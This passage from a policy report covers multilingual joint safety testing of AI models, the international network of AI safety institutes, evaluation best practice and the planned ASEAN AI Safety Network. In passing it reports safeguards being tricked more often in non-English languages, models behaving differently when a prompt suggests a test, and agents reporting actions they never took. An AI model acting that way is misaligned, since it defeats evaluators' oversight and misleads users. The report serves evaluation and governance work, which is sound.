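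Human scores can also be wrong. Korea's four reviewers disagreed significantly on several answers, and one reviewer sometimes changed their mind on a second reading. Only one person scored the Telugu answers. In February the Japanese scorers could see which model had written an answer and what the judge had decided, which may have made them agree with the judge too often. The organisers moved the judges' verdicts to a separate sheet in July. An institute with two native speakers should have both independently score the same 100 or so answers. If they disagree on 10 per cent of the answers, a judge that disagrees with them on 12 per cent is performing quite well.

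### Comparing the results

Human scorers judged the two models' answers in the February 2025 exercise acceptable 85.1 and 73.7 per cent of the time, averaged across languages. Other languages generally scored slightly below English, within about 10 to 15 per cent. The safeguards were weakest against attempts to trick the model. In Japan's own run, such attempts succeeded against one model 63.7 per cent of the time in Japanese and 26.3 per cent in English, and against the other 33 and 23 per cent of the time. On privacy, however, English scored about 8 points below the best other language for one model and 14 points below for the other.

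The agents did worse in July, when the larger model passed 46 per cent of tasks on average and the smaller one 23 per cent. Agents did slightly better in English overall, but this advantage disappeared for some models and kinds of task. With only 156 tasks per language, many of these differences could be due to chance.

An illustration with invented numbers shows how large a test has to be. Suppose a model fails on 12 per cent of prompts in one language and 18 per cent in another, with *n* different prompts in each. The standard error of the difference is

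√(0.12 × 0.88/*n* + 0.18 × 0.82/*n*)

and the 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the 6-point gap.

| Prompts in each language | Standard error | 95 per cent interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3.6 points | −1 to 13 points |
| 800 | 1.8 points | 2.5 to 9.5 points |

With 200 prompts, the institute can't rule out that the model is equally safe in both languages. With 800 it can, although the gap might still be anything from small to serious. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many prompts. The same calculation for the larger agent's pass rates, 57.1 per cent in English and 47.4 per cent in Farsi, gives an interval of about −1 to 21 points. This interval includes zero, so even a gap of almost 10 points was not conclusive.

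The best argument for joint testing is that institutes can share the work of writing prompts. If four institutes each write 200 prompts and translate the other 600 into their own languages, each has 800. Scoring 800 answers at two minutes each takes one speaker about 27 hours, which a very small institute can manage. Translation and scoring are harder to share because they need speakers of each language. But Malay is an official language of Malaysia, Brunei and Singapore, so those three countries could divide that work too.

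Pooling helps less when the institutes want separate results for each type of harm. Splitting 800 prompts equally among five types leaves 160 for each, so the interval for each type is wider than it would be with 200 prompts. The institutes would do better to choose one or two types that matter to all of them.

Using the same prompts in both languages can save effort, because each prompt serves as its own comparison. In the illustration with 200 prompts, the model fails on 24 in the first language and 36 in the second. If 18 of those prompts are the same, the model fails on 6 only in the first language and 18 only in the second, and the interval for the gap shrinks to about 1 to 11 points. This works only if the institutes keep the result for each prompt as well as the totals. Korea did, and found 98 cases in which a trick worked only in Korean and 29 in which it worked only in English. If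 the language made no difference, those 127 cases should have split about evenly.

Adding prompts to a test does not correct errors caused by a biased judge or a bad translation. The judge that missed half the unacceptable Japanese answers would probably miss half of them in a test ten times the size. The confidence interval would be narrower, so the result would look more reliable even though it would be just as inaccurate.

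### Publishing

The Network published a summary of the multilingual exercise in February 2025 and the full report in June. Singapore put the prompts and scoring measures on Moonshot for anyone to use, so other countries can repeat the test or add a language. However, institutes should hold back some prompts so that developers can't train on them.

The full reports disclose their weaknesses, including single runs and few scorers. The members have since agreed on some principles for reporting. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* says that evaluators should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat them, include estimates of uncertainty and make the main findings clear to non-specialists. The most useful addition to a joint test report would be a table of results for each prompt, with the human and automated scores side by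 side.

### Two-country tests and red teaming

Two institutes can run a joint test without waiting for the whole Network. After the July 2025 exercise showed that agents mishandle sensitive data even when nobody is attacking them, Singapore and Korea studied the problem more closely. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes 12 routine tasks, such as taking on a new employee, and five types of leakage, including failing to recognise that a password is sensitive and failing to consider who will read a message. Each side contributed scenarios, simulated tools and scoring criteria. Two teams can settle a disputed task in one call, so this format suits a newcomer with an experienced partner.

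Singapore's AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge tests for cultural bias by bringing together people from several countries to look for faults in AI models. The Japan AI Safety Institute takes part regularly and invited Japanese security companies to join the January 2026 session. People who attack a model in their own language don't depend on translated prompts, and they may find an insult or stereotype that a foreign test writer would not have thought of. Red teaming is poor at showing how often a fault occurs, but institutes can measure this by turning the best discoveries into prompts for the next joint test.

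## Joining the international network of institutes

The International Network, which ran the three large joint exercises, has ten members: Japan, South Korea and Singapore from Asia, and Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and the United States. It meets about three times a year and publishes guidance, but it has no power over its members. It has not published any rules on how to join.

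### What members commit to

The members launched the Network in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 with a mission statement. In it, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) set out four areas of work:

- research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, with members sharing the most relevant results
- common best practices for testing, which may include joint exercises and sharing the results of national tests
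- shared approaches to questions such as how to interpret a test
- inclusion, which means giving countries at all levels of development access to information and technical tools.

The wording commits members to little. They "plan" to do these things, and each of the four paragraphs includes "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". A member could skip every joint test without breaching a commitment. Joining therefore carries little legal risk for a government, but membership doesn't entitle it to see other members' results.

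At the launch, governments and private funders committed more than 11 million dollars to research on synthetic content, such as faked voices and images, according to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch*. South Korea promised 1.8 million dollars a year for four years through its own institute's programme. These were separate national and private commitments, and there is no sign of a common fund that a new member would have to pay into.

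### Admission, fees and coordination

Neither the mission statement nor NIST's account of the launch mentions an admission procedure, a vote or a membership fee. NIST left governance and structure for the members to discuss in San Francisco. Before that meeting, *Safer together*, an essay by the policy organisation The Future Society, urged the members to settle clear criteria and terms for membership there. If they did, the terms are not public. NIST called the ten "initial members", which suggests it expected more to join, but the list was the same in July 2026, so a candidate has no precedent to follow.

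Most likely, the current members would decide together whether to admit a candidate, and each would keep paying for its own staff and travel. According to the Japan AI Safety Institute, the heads of the institutes discussed the Network's future operation at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, so a candidate probably has to convince them.

A candidate may not need a body called an institute to join. The network's mission statement also covers "government mandated offices", and France was a founding member before it announced its institute, as Thurnherr noted in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025). The EU holds a seat as a region, which The Future Society saw as a model for other groups of countries. ASEAN AI Safe could apply on the same basis if it had someone able to discuss test results on its behalf.

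The United States was the network's first chair. Britain became coordinator in December 2025 and describes the role as covering 2026, so another member may take over in 2027. This arrangement resembles a rotating secretariat, one of three options The Future Society compared. The other two were a permanent office in one country and an office inside an organisation such as the OECD or the UN. Rotation shares the work and stops one country from dominating, but each new coordinator can change the priorities and lose track of its predecessor's work. An intergovernmental host could charge members according to the size of their economies and would probably have to publish its admission rules. That would help small states, but the host's procedures could delay the response to a new risk.

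### Dropping "safety" from the name

In early December 2025 the members met in San Diego, alongside the AI research conference NeurIPS, and confirmed the Network's change of name, which replaced "Safety Institutes" with "Measurement, Evaluation and Science". The UK government gave the official reason in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, saying that the Network's priorities had evolved and that the science of measurement had to keep pace with the technology. The government also argued that people will adopt AI only if they trust it.

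The network has dropped "safety" from its name, a change that MLex highlighted in its headline, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025). CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* describes a change in the network's mandate as well as its name. On a sceptical reading, the members, led by the United States, have moved away from preventing harm and towards promoting AI.

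There is some evidence that the Network has shifted its focus away from safety. Its founding statement included suggesting solutions to AI's risks to minimise harm, but its newer descriptions of itself mention only measuring and evaluating capabilities. Britain and the United States had also removed "safety" from the names of their own institutes earlier in 2025. In NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the American center said it takes part to further practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

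The Network's published work was mostly about test methods even before it dropped "safety" from its name, and its three Asian members still have the word in theirs. A government that wants good relations with both Washington and Beijing should probably worry less about the name than about the American center's stated aims. Membership commits a country to very little, but it may look like taking sides.

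### From San Diego to Seoul

In February 2026 the Network published eight areas of consensus and five open questions from the San Diego discussions. Any careful tester would accept most of the consensus, such as setting a clear objective and checking transcripts for errors even when resources are short. Members also agreed that evaluators should describe each evaluation separately in their reports, which makes it harder to hide a bad result in a good average. The most useful point for an Asian candidate is that tests should consider different languages and cultures, because this gives a government with little money but many native speakers a good argument for membership.

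The open questions, as the UK AI Security Institute lists them, are:

- whether a test should start from a theory of how the measured ability could lead to real harm
- what to measure first when money, staff and time are limited
- which information to share
- how flexible report templates should be
- how to test whole AI systems rather than models alone.

The Network held its fifth meeting that month at the India summit, where members planned to compare lessons and agree on priorities.

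The Network next met in Seoul in July, alongside the International Conference on Machine Learning. Companies and civil society organisations also attended. Members showed each other their testing tools and discussed the difficulties of evaluating agents. The Network finished its first best-practice guide at about the same time, and three members published papers on the open questions: Singapore on testing systems, Canada on sharing information and France on working with scarce resources. According to UK AISI, the next guidance will focus particularly on agents.

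### The first best-practice guide

*Best Practice* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is for outside evaluators who run existing tests and score the answers automatically. Its advice has four parts.

Before relying on a benchmark, evaluators should read some of its questions to see whether it measures what they want to know. They should avoid a benchmark that every leading model nearly masters, because the scores will be too similar to distinguish the models, and consider whether a model has already seen the questions in training. The purpose of the test also affects the scoring. For example, a company testing a hiring tool has to decide whether it is worse to miss a good candidate or to let a weak one through.

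The second is about comparability. Every model must be scored by the same rule, but the prompts can differ. If the evaluator wants to know how a bank's standard prompt works with two models, both models should get that same prompt, but finding the most each model can do may require a different prompt for each.

The third part covers elicitation, or drawing out what a model can do. Evaluators should not adjust their prompts on the same questions they use for the final result, because doing so could inflate the score. As a starting point, the Network suggests using two to five questions for a first look, 70 to 80 per cent for tuning and the rest for the reported score.

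This split has a serious drawback when there are few questions. Suppose pharmacists have written 400 questions about medicines, and a chatbot gives dangerous advice on 10 per cent of them.

| Questions for the first look and tuning | Questions for the result | 95 per cent margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 305 | 95 | ±6.0 points |
| 105 | 295 | ±3.4 points |
| None | 400 | ±2.9 points |

The Network adds in a footnote that the absolute size of the tuning set usually matters more than its percentage of all the questions, so an institute with 400 questions could reasonably tune on 100. An institute that tests a finished product exactly as the public will use it may not need to tune at all.

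The fourth part covers running the test and finding mistakes. Evaluators should begin with small runs and record the model's version and settings. They should also record the provider, because two companies can serve the same model with different capabilities. A low score may come from a badly configured copy, and a high one from a model that searched for the answers online. Models may also behave differently when something in the prompt suggests a test. Evaluators find such problems mainly by reading the transcripts of strange or failed runs, and software such as Inspect and Moonshot keeps the logs.

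The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) does not cover red teaming, agents, interpreting results or building new tests, among other topics. The lack of guidance on building tests is the most serious omission for much of Asia, because an evaluator who needs a medicine test in Khmer or Sinhala will probably have to build it. The Network also does not specify which steps a poorly funded institute may skip, a question the French paper discusses.

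### Singapore's paper on whole systems

The same weakness in a model can do different damage in different products. A general-purpose model that makes things up might invent a historical fact, while a customer-service chatbot built on it might invent a refund policy. An agent with access to the accounts might pay the wrong refund or report a payment it never made. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) uses examples like these to argue that good scores on public benchmarks don't show that a product is fit to launch.

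The institute recommends that testers first establish what the product can do, how it could fail and which safeguards it has. They then build an environment with the same tools, filters and memory as the real product, but isolated so that a test can't send a real email. The test questions should resemble real use, so a system that writes medical notes should be tested with consultation summaries rather than multiple-choice questions. Testers should also check whether an agent's account of its actions is true. An agent with a fixed procedure should follow the exact sequence, while a more open-ended one may reach the right result through different steps.

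No universal pass mark exists for such tests. The institute suggests first listing the failures that are unacceptable however rarely they occur, and repeating the test until they stop. For everything else, the tester can compare the system with its previous version, a similar product or a person doing the same job. A health ministry testing a chatbot could put fatal drug combinations on the list and compare the chatbot's vaguer answers with those of a telephone helpline.

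Testing whole systems makes results hard to compare between countries, although such comparison is much of the purpose of a network. The Singapore institute acknowledges this problem and calls for shared reporting standards.

### What institutes share and hold back

Thurnherr proposes that Britain and the United States ask two questions before sharing information with the Network: whether it contains a company's secrets, and whether a leak could help someone build more capable AI or threaten national security. The answers determine which of three tiers the information belongs in.

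| Tier | Examples |
|---|---|
| Share by default | Testing standards, test software, definitions of an AI incident, lessons on how to build up an institute |
| Decide case by case | Detailed test methods, early research, forecasts, results for models already on the market |
| Hold back, or share with a trusted ally | Results for unreleased models, access to those models, model weights, reports of cyber incidents at AI companies |

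One reason to hold back the last tier is that the risk of a leak grows with the number of recipients. If each recipient independently has a 2 per cent chance of leaking a document in a given year, the risk is 2 per cent with one recipient but about 17 per cent (1 − 0.98⁹) with nine. An institute could also lose its access to models because of a leak.

Sharing too little also causes problems. Institutes repeat each other's work, and companies face different demands in each country. Thurnherr also worries that developers might move to wherever the standards are weakest. But too much sharing could leave every institute using the same method, so that nobody notices when it is wrong.

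Canada's institute is somewhat more willing to share information with the Network. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry ministry (ISED), treats openness as the default and distinguishes three audiences. The public gets a test's purpose, method, settings and limitations. Trusted bodies can receive more sensitive material, and the developer may need the full details of a weakness to fix it. The institute names the Network's members as suitable recipients of methods for breaking a model's safeguards, if the transfer is secure.

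It would still withhold test questions that contain instructions for weapons or cyberattacks from everyone except vetted recipients who need them. ISED also points out that a developer can generate similar questions from published ones, so institutes would have to withhold a large share of their ordinary test questions too. A small institute with only 200 questions in its language can't publish many of them, so it should at least describe how it wrote and checked them.

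Graded sharing seems right, but under Thurnherr's scheme a small state gets the least early warning about a dangerous model, which is what it needs most. Institutes could ease this by sharing warnings without the test methods. For example, a member could tell the others that a model's safeguards fail in Malay and that hospitals should delay using it, without sending the prompts that broke the safeguards. This would reveal much less than sharing the full test, although just knowing that an attack is possible can help an attacker.

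For now, the closest cooperation seems to happen between pairs of members. The British Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) covers information on frontier risks, coordinated evaluations and possible staff exchanges. In Asia, the Korean institute presented its model evaluations and its red teaming of multimodal systems at the October workshop with Japan, according to Akinai. A new member will probably have to build such relationships itself, since joining the Network doesn't automatically provide them.

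### Is a seat worth the time?

Suppose an institute sends two people to three meetings a year, each taking a week including travel, and one person spends half a day a week on drafts and calls. This takes about 11 person-weeks over a 46-week working year, which is about 5 per cent of the working time of a team of five but about 0.1 per cent for an institute the size of Britain's. A joint test would add translation and scoring work. The people who go to the meetings are also likely to be those who would otherwise run the tests.

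In return, a member can influence which languages and subjects the joint tests cover. It can also find mistakes that it would miss alone, as Singapore did when its arithmetic score came out too low. The Future Society expected further savings if institutes specialised and accepted each other's evaluations, but the mission statement doesn't oblige members to accept foreign results. Relying heavily on a partner's tests is also risky, because a diplomatic quarrel could end the cooperation. For a team of five, joining is probably worthwhile once it runs its own tests, since before then it would mostly be listening to other members.

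A non-member can already use most of what the Network produces. The guide, the members' papers and the reports on the joint exercises are public, and Inspect, Moonshot and Japan's testing tool are free. Non-members have no say in the agenda and no access to the more sensitive material, though scientists from non-member governments attended the Network's San Francisco meeting. Members also work with non-members outside the Network. The Japan AI Safety Institute has exchanged views with ASEAN and Malaysia, and has run joint training with Japan's development agency and the ASEAN-Japan Cybersecurity Capacity Building Centre.

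## Building a regional network: the ASEAN AI Safety Network

Ten of ASEAN's eleven members do not belong to the International Network, and most have no institute to send to its meetings. Malaysia proposed a regional network open to all eleven, and ASEAN's leaders agreed on 26 October 2025 to create one. The network, called ASEAN AI Safe, is voluntary and non-binding. In mid-July 2026 it had a founding declaration and a promised base in Kuala Lumpur, but ASEAN had not yet formally established it.

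### From Malaysia's proposal to the declaration

ASEAN's digital ministers endorsed the project at their January 2025 meeting in Bangkok. Malaysia's digital ministry then led a feasibility study and consulted the other members, according to MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network to advance AI safety* (2025). MyDIGITAL, an agency under the ministry, did this work through a centre it runs with the World Economic Forum.

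Malaysia chaired ASEAN in 2025 and made the network one of its 18 Priority Economic Deliverables, the results it promised to achieve as chair. This gave the project a deadline but placed AI safety in the economic part of ASEAN's work, where it competes with trade and growth. At the opening of the ASEAN AI Malaysia Summit in August, ASEAN's secretary-general, Kao (2025), said that ASEAN was still developing the declaration under Malaysia's leadership. The leaders adopted it two months later in Kuala Lumpur. The declaration opens with the members' shared interest in using AI's potential while reducing its risks (ASEAN, 2025).

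The declaration took only nine months, probably because it settled so little. According to CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*, the network is to share knowledge, coordinate research and support national and regional safeguards, working with companies, universities and civil society. The leaders left the operating framework and a "sustainable funding model" to the digital ministers, and asked Malaysia to bring them a formal proposal.

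Malaysia also wanted the network to give the region more influence abroad. Adrian Marcellus, the head of MyDIGITAL, spoke of a "better voice on the global stage", Gonzalez reported in *The ASEAN AI Safety Network to advance AI safety for the region*. This aim requires less technical capacity than testing does, since eleven governments can agree on a joint position without engineers.

### What exists in December 2026

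The announced dates for the network have slipped. Two days after the leaders' declaration, Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, said that the headquarters would open in Kuala Lumpur in early 2026, according to The Star's *Asean AI Safety Network regional HQ to be established in KL* (2025). The US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Expected to Launch in 2026* (2025) reported that Malaysia was expected to present its proposal to the digital ministers in January. The ministers would then endorse it, and the headquarters would follow, with its own secretariat and a governing council of senior officials.

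The ministers met in Hanoi on 15 and 16 January 2026. The next day Gobind announced that the secretariat would be in Kuala Lumpur and that the ministers had endorsed the leaders' declaration, as The Star reported in *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL* (2026). ASEAN's *Joint Media Statement* (2026), the ministers' own account, includes a commitment to "operationalise" the network but does not mention a secretariat, a budget or Malaysia's proposal. The ministers may well have approved the location without publishing the decision, but the public evidence for it comes from Malaysia, the secretariat's host.

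The ministers also called the network "newly established" in that statement. Six months later, on 18 July, Kao (2026) said in Shanghai that it "will be formally established within this year" (*Remarks at the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance*). It is unclear whether this has happened. Neither ASEAN nor Malaysia appears to have announced an opening, a director, a staff number, a budget or a work programme. Until they do, a government that wants help with testing should treat the network as still planned, though it has a host, and look for a partner elsewhere.

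### Who starts, approves and pays for a project

ASEAN AI Safe will join a chain of existing bodies, most of which meet only a few times a year.

| Body | Role in AI work |
|---|---|
| Leaders | Adopt declarations and set priorities, usually at two summits a year |
| Digital ministers | Endorse projects each January; decide the network's structure and funding |
| Digital senior officials | Lead ASEAN's work on AI and advise its other bodies |
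| Working Group on AI Governance | Supports the senior officials on policy, safety, law and standards |
| ASEAN AI Safe | Will support both groups of officials with research, training and shared knowledge |

Singapore leads the Working Group on AI Governance, which dates from 2024. In the *Bangkok Digital Declaration* (2025), ASEAN's ministers widened the group's work to include safety, laws and standards. They also encouraged ASEAN's other bodies, such as those responsible for health, to consult the digital senior officials about their AI projects. The leaders confirmed this arrangement in the statement issued after the October summit, in the paragraph that also records their adoption of the network (ASEAN, 2025).

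The planned governing council would have the senior officials both direct the network and receive its advice, so a warning about a dangerous product would reach the right people quickly. But ASEAN works by consensus, and an official whose ministry had bought the product might be able to delay or soften the warning.

Projects normally start with a member state, as the network did with Malaysia. Senior officials and telecoms regulators share a manual, which ASEAN revised in January 2026, on administering and funding projects. The ministers then endorse a batch of projects for the year. They endorsed 17 for 2026, and ASEAN carried out 82 from 2021 to 2025, or about 16 a year. An AI safety project therefore has to compete for attention with projects on undersea cables, online scams and mobile roaming charges. ASEAN does not seem to have decided whether the network's secretariat may propose projects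 itself or will need a member to do so.

The working group is ASEAN's contact point for companies on AI, and one of its methods is to hold dialogues with them. One completed example is the Public-Private Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence. The project, supported by the ASEAN ICT Fund, gathered companies' views and turned them into recommendations. The ministers noted the work in Hanoi. According to ASEAN, each member can choose the actions that suit its priorities, institutions and level of technology. A member can also choose none of them, and the ministers' statement includes no request to report back.

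A safety test could take the same route, but it would be slow. Suppose Malaysia, Brunei and Singapore agree in February 2027 to test medicine chatbots in Malay. They would have just missed the ministers' January meeting, so if they need regional money, they may have to wait until January 2028 for approval. By then the suppliers will probably have replaced the models. The three governments would do better to pay for the first test themselves, since it would cost little. They could then show the ministers the results and ask them to fund versions in Thai, Khmer and other languages.

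### Three sources of money

The ASEAN ICT Fund became the ASEAN Digital Fund in January 2026, with new terms of reference. It is the obvious source of funding for a workshop, a set of translated test questions or a joint test, but it looks less suitable for a secretariat, which needs money every year.

The second source is Malaysia, which has an obvious interest in the network's success. A host government usually provides offices and often lends staff, which would let the network start before the other ten members agree on contributions. But a secretariat that depends on one government's budget is vulnerable to that government's elections and spending cuts, and the other members may come to see it as a Malaysian office rather than a regional one.

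An invented budget shows what the alternative might cost.

| Item | Dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Six staff at 50,000 dollars each, including overheads | 300,000 |
| Two meetings, with two delegates from each of 11 members at 1,500 dollars a person | 66,000 |
| Translation, scoring and computing for joint tests | 134,000 |
| Total | 500,000 |

If all members paid equally, as they do for ASEAN's main secretariat, each would owe about 45,000 dollars a year. If the three poorest paid nothing, the other eight would owe 62,500 each. These are small sums for Singapore or Indonesia, so the main difficulty is probably getting eleven finance ministries to promise the money every year. Exempting the poorest would cost the others little, and it would address a concern Brunei has raised. At a regional meeting in June 2026, Brunei asked that funding mechanisms stay open to every member whatever its circumstances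 or level of development, according to Asia News Network's *ASEAN regional meeting focuses on sustainable innovation, digital integration* (2026).

Foreign partners are the third source. The ministers' Hanoi statement describes digital work plans for 2026 with ten of them, three of which are international organisations and the rest governments or the EU. Nearly all of the plans touch on AI, but the statement mentions the network only in connection with the World Bank's plan. ASEAN reports that this plan includes collaboration with the working group and the network, as well as digital identity and cross-border data. South Korea and ASEAN hope to cooperate more on AI safety, and Japan announced a partnership with ASEAN on AI safety and security in November 2026, as the Russian state outlet Sputnik Việt Nam reported in *ASEAN* (2026).

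Partner funding can end for reasons unrelated to the project. The United States supported the preparation of the ASEAN Responsible AI Roadmap, which the digital ministers approved in January 2025. Within days of their meeting, President Donald Trump took office and froze most American development aid, and by July his administration had closed the aid agency USAID. Officials continued to cooperate, and AI remains a priority in the 2026 work plan with the United States. The freeze did not stop the roadmap because it was already finished. But a secretariat that paid its staff from the same source would have had to dismiss them or find another donor within weeks.

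ASEAN AI Safe can still use foreign money safely if it pays its permanent staff from members' contributions and reserves grants for work that can stop when the funding ends. A grant might pay for 1,000 test questions in Lao, which would remain useful if the donor left. The network should also keep control of the questions and the software, so that a donor can't take them when it leaves.

### The guides and the roadmap

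ASEAN began publishing advice on AI in February 2024, when it adopted the *ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics*. Kao calls it a baseline standard for the region. The voluntary guide is for organisations that develop or use AI. It sets out seven principles, including fairness, transparency, and security and safety, and covers practical matters such as who in a company is responsible for an AI system and how much control a person should keep over its decisions. A bank could use it to decide that software may approve small loans alone but must pass large ones to an employee.

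In January 2025, the digital ministers approved an expanded guide that covers generative AI, which produces text, images and sound. The guide discusses risks such as false answers and deepfakes, and its recommendations cover testing and incident reporting. Both subjects would suit the network well, because a government that agrees chatbots should be tested may still lack test questions in its own language, a scoring rule and someone to contact when a product fails.

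The roadmap, which runs from 2025 to 2030, shifts the focus from companies to governments. The contents list published by ASEAN (2025) divides the roadmap's recommendations into two parts. The cross-cutting part covers skills, fairness and inclusion, governance, and regional cooperation. The targeted part takes up 58 of the 92 pages of recommendations and largely follows the practical headings of the first guide. Its section on risk mitigation, monitoring and operations is 16 pages long.

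An annex gives a method for assessing a country's readiness, and the roadmap uses tiers of readiness because the same advice would not suit every country. A government in a low tier might start by naming a responsible office and training the officials who buy software. One in a higher tier could already be testing products and helping its neighbours do the same. The main benefit of the tiers may be that a small ministry can leave most of a long document for later.

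A country's tier describes its institutions, not the AI systems it uses, so even a well-prepared government can buy a dangerous chatbot. A country can also be ready in one respect and unprepared in another. For example, a university in a low-tier country may have the region's best speakers of a minority language. Even if ASEAN AI Safe uses the tiers to decide who receives training, it should not use them to decide who can contribute.

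### The case for a voluntary network

The main argument for a voluntary network is based on the differences between the members. Chua and colleagues describe a regional approach that combines local regulation with regional coordination and is shaped by the region's cultural diversity, political pluralism and uneven development. A duty to test AI systems would have little effect in a country without testers. Since ASEAN decides by consensus, the least prepared members could also block such a duty or insist on one so weak that it changed nothing. A voluntary network can admit every member now and let each do more as it gains staff.

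A non-binding network also lets small groups of countries start work. Three Malay-speaking countries can run a test without asking Vietnam and Laos to join, then publish the method for others to copy. Under a binding agreement, all eleven members might first have to agree on their obligations to each other.

ASEAN can make binding agreements when its members want them enough. On 14 November 2026 its ministers signed the Digital Economy Framework Agreement, which they expect to enter into force in early 2027, according to Xinhua's *49th ASEAN Summit kicks off in Philippines* (2026). Kao describes it as a legally binding, region-wide agreement that covers cooperation on AI. The members had been negotiating since 2023, so they took about three years to sign it, compared with nine months for the network's declaration. But that comparison makes progress on the network look faster than it was,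 because nine months after the declaration the network had still not been formally established.

In trade, members also have a reason to accept obligations, because each gains access to the others' markets by opening its own. A government that reports a failed AI test has no similar incentive, since the report mostly benefits its neighbours and may embarrass a ministry or annoy a supplier.

### No duty to share

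Suppose five members each test the same chatbot, and each has an independent 20 per cent chance of finding a particular dangerous fault. If all five share what they find, the chance that everyone learns about the fault rises to 67 per cent (1 − 0.8⁵). But a member that keeps its own results secret still has a 67 per cent chance, as long as the other four share. Every member is therefore tempted to use the others' results without sharing its own, and if all of them do so, each member's chance falls back to 20 per cent.

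Defenders of the voluntary design can point to the ASEAN Regional Computer Emergency Response Team, through which members exchange warnings about cyberattacks. ASEAN launched it in October 2024 and says that all members and the ASEAN Secretariat have been using its information-sharing platform since May 2025. Governments seem willing to connect to a regional warning system if they expect to need its warnings. The example is encouraging but incomplete, because members may have accounts on the platform without posting bad news there. The cybersecurity body also had an easier start because it could link existing national response teams, whereas Singapore is the only ASEAN member with an AI safety institute.

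The network could make members less tempted to stay silent about failures by asking only for one-page notices that leave out the prompts that caused them. The secretariat could publish the number of notices from each member every January, just before the ministers meet, which would put some pressure on members to report without legally requiring it. A member could still send trivial notices to raise its count, so the secretariat would need someone who can tell serious failures from minor ones.

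If that failed, the members could later make a narrow duty binding, such as warning each other about faults that could kill someone. This would be much easier to negotiate than a general duty to test, and even a country without testers could comply by passing on reports from its hospitals.

### Overlap with the working group

The second objection is that ASEAN already has a working group that covers AI safety. Its tasks have included safety since January 2025, and it also trains officials and deals with companies. In ASEAN's *2026 Hanoi Digital Declaration* (2026), the ministers put collective safety efforts under the working group's lead and describe the network as one of its "supporting mechanisms". A country with two AI specialists will probably have to send the same two people to both the working group and the network.

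That wording at least makes clear who is in charge. It also suggests a sensible division of work, in which the working group's officials agree on policy and the network's staff supply the technical evidence. For instance, the working group might decide that public hospitals should test chatbots before using them, and the network would write the test, train people to score it and compare the results. The officials meet only a few times a year and can't do that work between meetings.

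Whether the overlap is wasteful therefore depends on whom the secretariat hires. If its staff mainly organise conferences, the working group could do that work with one more assistant, and the money would be better spent on translators. At least two of the first six employees should be able to run a test and find the mistakes in it. The two bodies should also hold their meetings in the same week and city, which would save the smallest delegations a second trip.

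### Safety among other digital priorities

ASEAN has many reasons to promote AI but few people working on AI safety. The Philippines, which chaired ASEAN in 2026, chose AI for small firms as one of its economic priorities. ASEAN's leaders welcomed this in their statement after the May summit, noting that such firms make up about 95 per cent of the region's enterprises (ASEAN 2026). Kao said in July that members were preparing a leaders' declaration and an action plan on the same subject for November. Even the network's supporters describe it partly as a way to promote AI. MyDIGITAL lists "AI safety adoption" among the network's aims and presents the network as a way to balance innovation with protection against new risks.

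This worry seems justified, because a minister can easily count the firms that have started using AI but not the accidents that testing prevented. When money is short, governments are likely to cut the testing programme first.

Plans to help small firms adopt AI could give the network its first useful job. A shop owner who uses a chatbot to answer customers has no way to test it, and thousands of shops may use the same product. If ASEAN recommends or subsidises a shared tool, one good test in each language could protect all of them. The network could ask for a small share of each adoption programme's budget to pay for these tests. It would then depend on the programmes it was checking, so it should agree with them in advance that it may publish bad results.

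### What Singapore's chairmanship may change

Singapore took over the ASEAN chairmanship for 2027 at the close of the Manila summit on 17 November 2026. Its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said the theme would be deeper integration and wider partnerships, according to Xinhua's *49th ASEAN Summit concludes in Philippines* (2026). Its digital minister, Josephine Teo, had announced in June that Singapore would build on the Philippines' work with small firms. The plans include shared AI tools and easier movement of data across borders, according to Baharudin's *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows* (2026). Singapore also wants to align members' approaches to AI governance, according to Goh's *Singapore to advance AI agenda as Asean chair* (2026).

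Singapore is unusually well placed to help the network because it leads the working group, runs the region's only AI safety institute and has a seat in the International Network. Its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, has called at the United Nations for common rules and testing standards, and possibly a new international institution to manage AI's risks (CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* (2026)). A regional network that produced comparable tests in several languages would do more to support these proposals than further speeches.

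Singapore will not control the network's budget, however. The chair of the digital ministers' meetings rotates separately from the chair of the ASEAN summits. Vietnam chaired the ministers' meeting in Hanoi in January 2026, while the Philippines held the ASEAN chair. Brunei, the vice-chair in Hanoi, will host the next meeting in Bandar Seri Begawan in January 2027. All eleven members must still agree to any decision on the network's structure or funding.

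Malaysia may also be reluctant to see a project it started become a branch of Singapore's institute. The two countries could avoid this by dividing the work. The secretariat in Kuala Lumpur would collect requests, recruit native speakers and send out warnings. Singapore's testers would run the models centrally on Moonshot, as they did for the International Network's multilingual exercise, and train visiting staff to take over. If Singapore made one such test a priority as chair, the members could have results before its year ends, even if they had not yet agreed on the secretariat's budget.

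## Agreements with AI companies and with larger powers

Most of the strongest AI models come from American companies, so an Asian institute that wants to test one before its release needs the developer's consent. In June 2026 it became clear that the American government can also cut off access.

### What early access is worth

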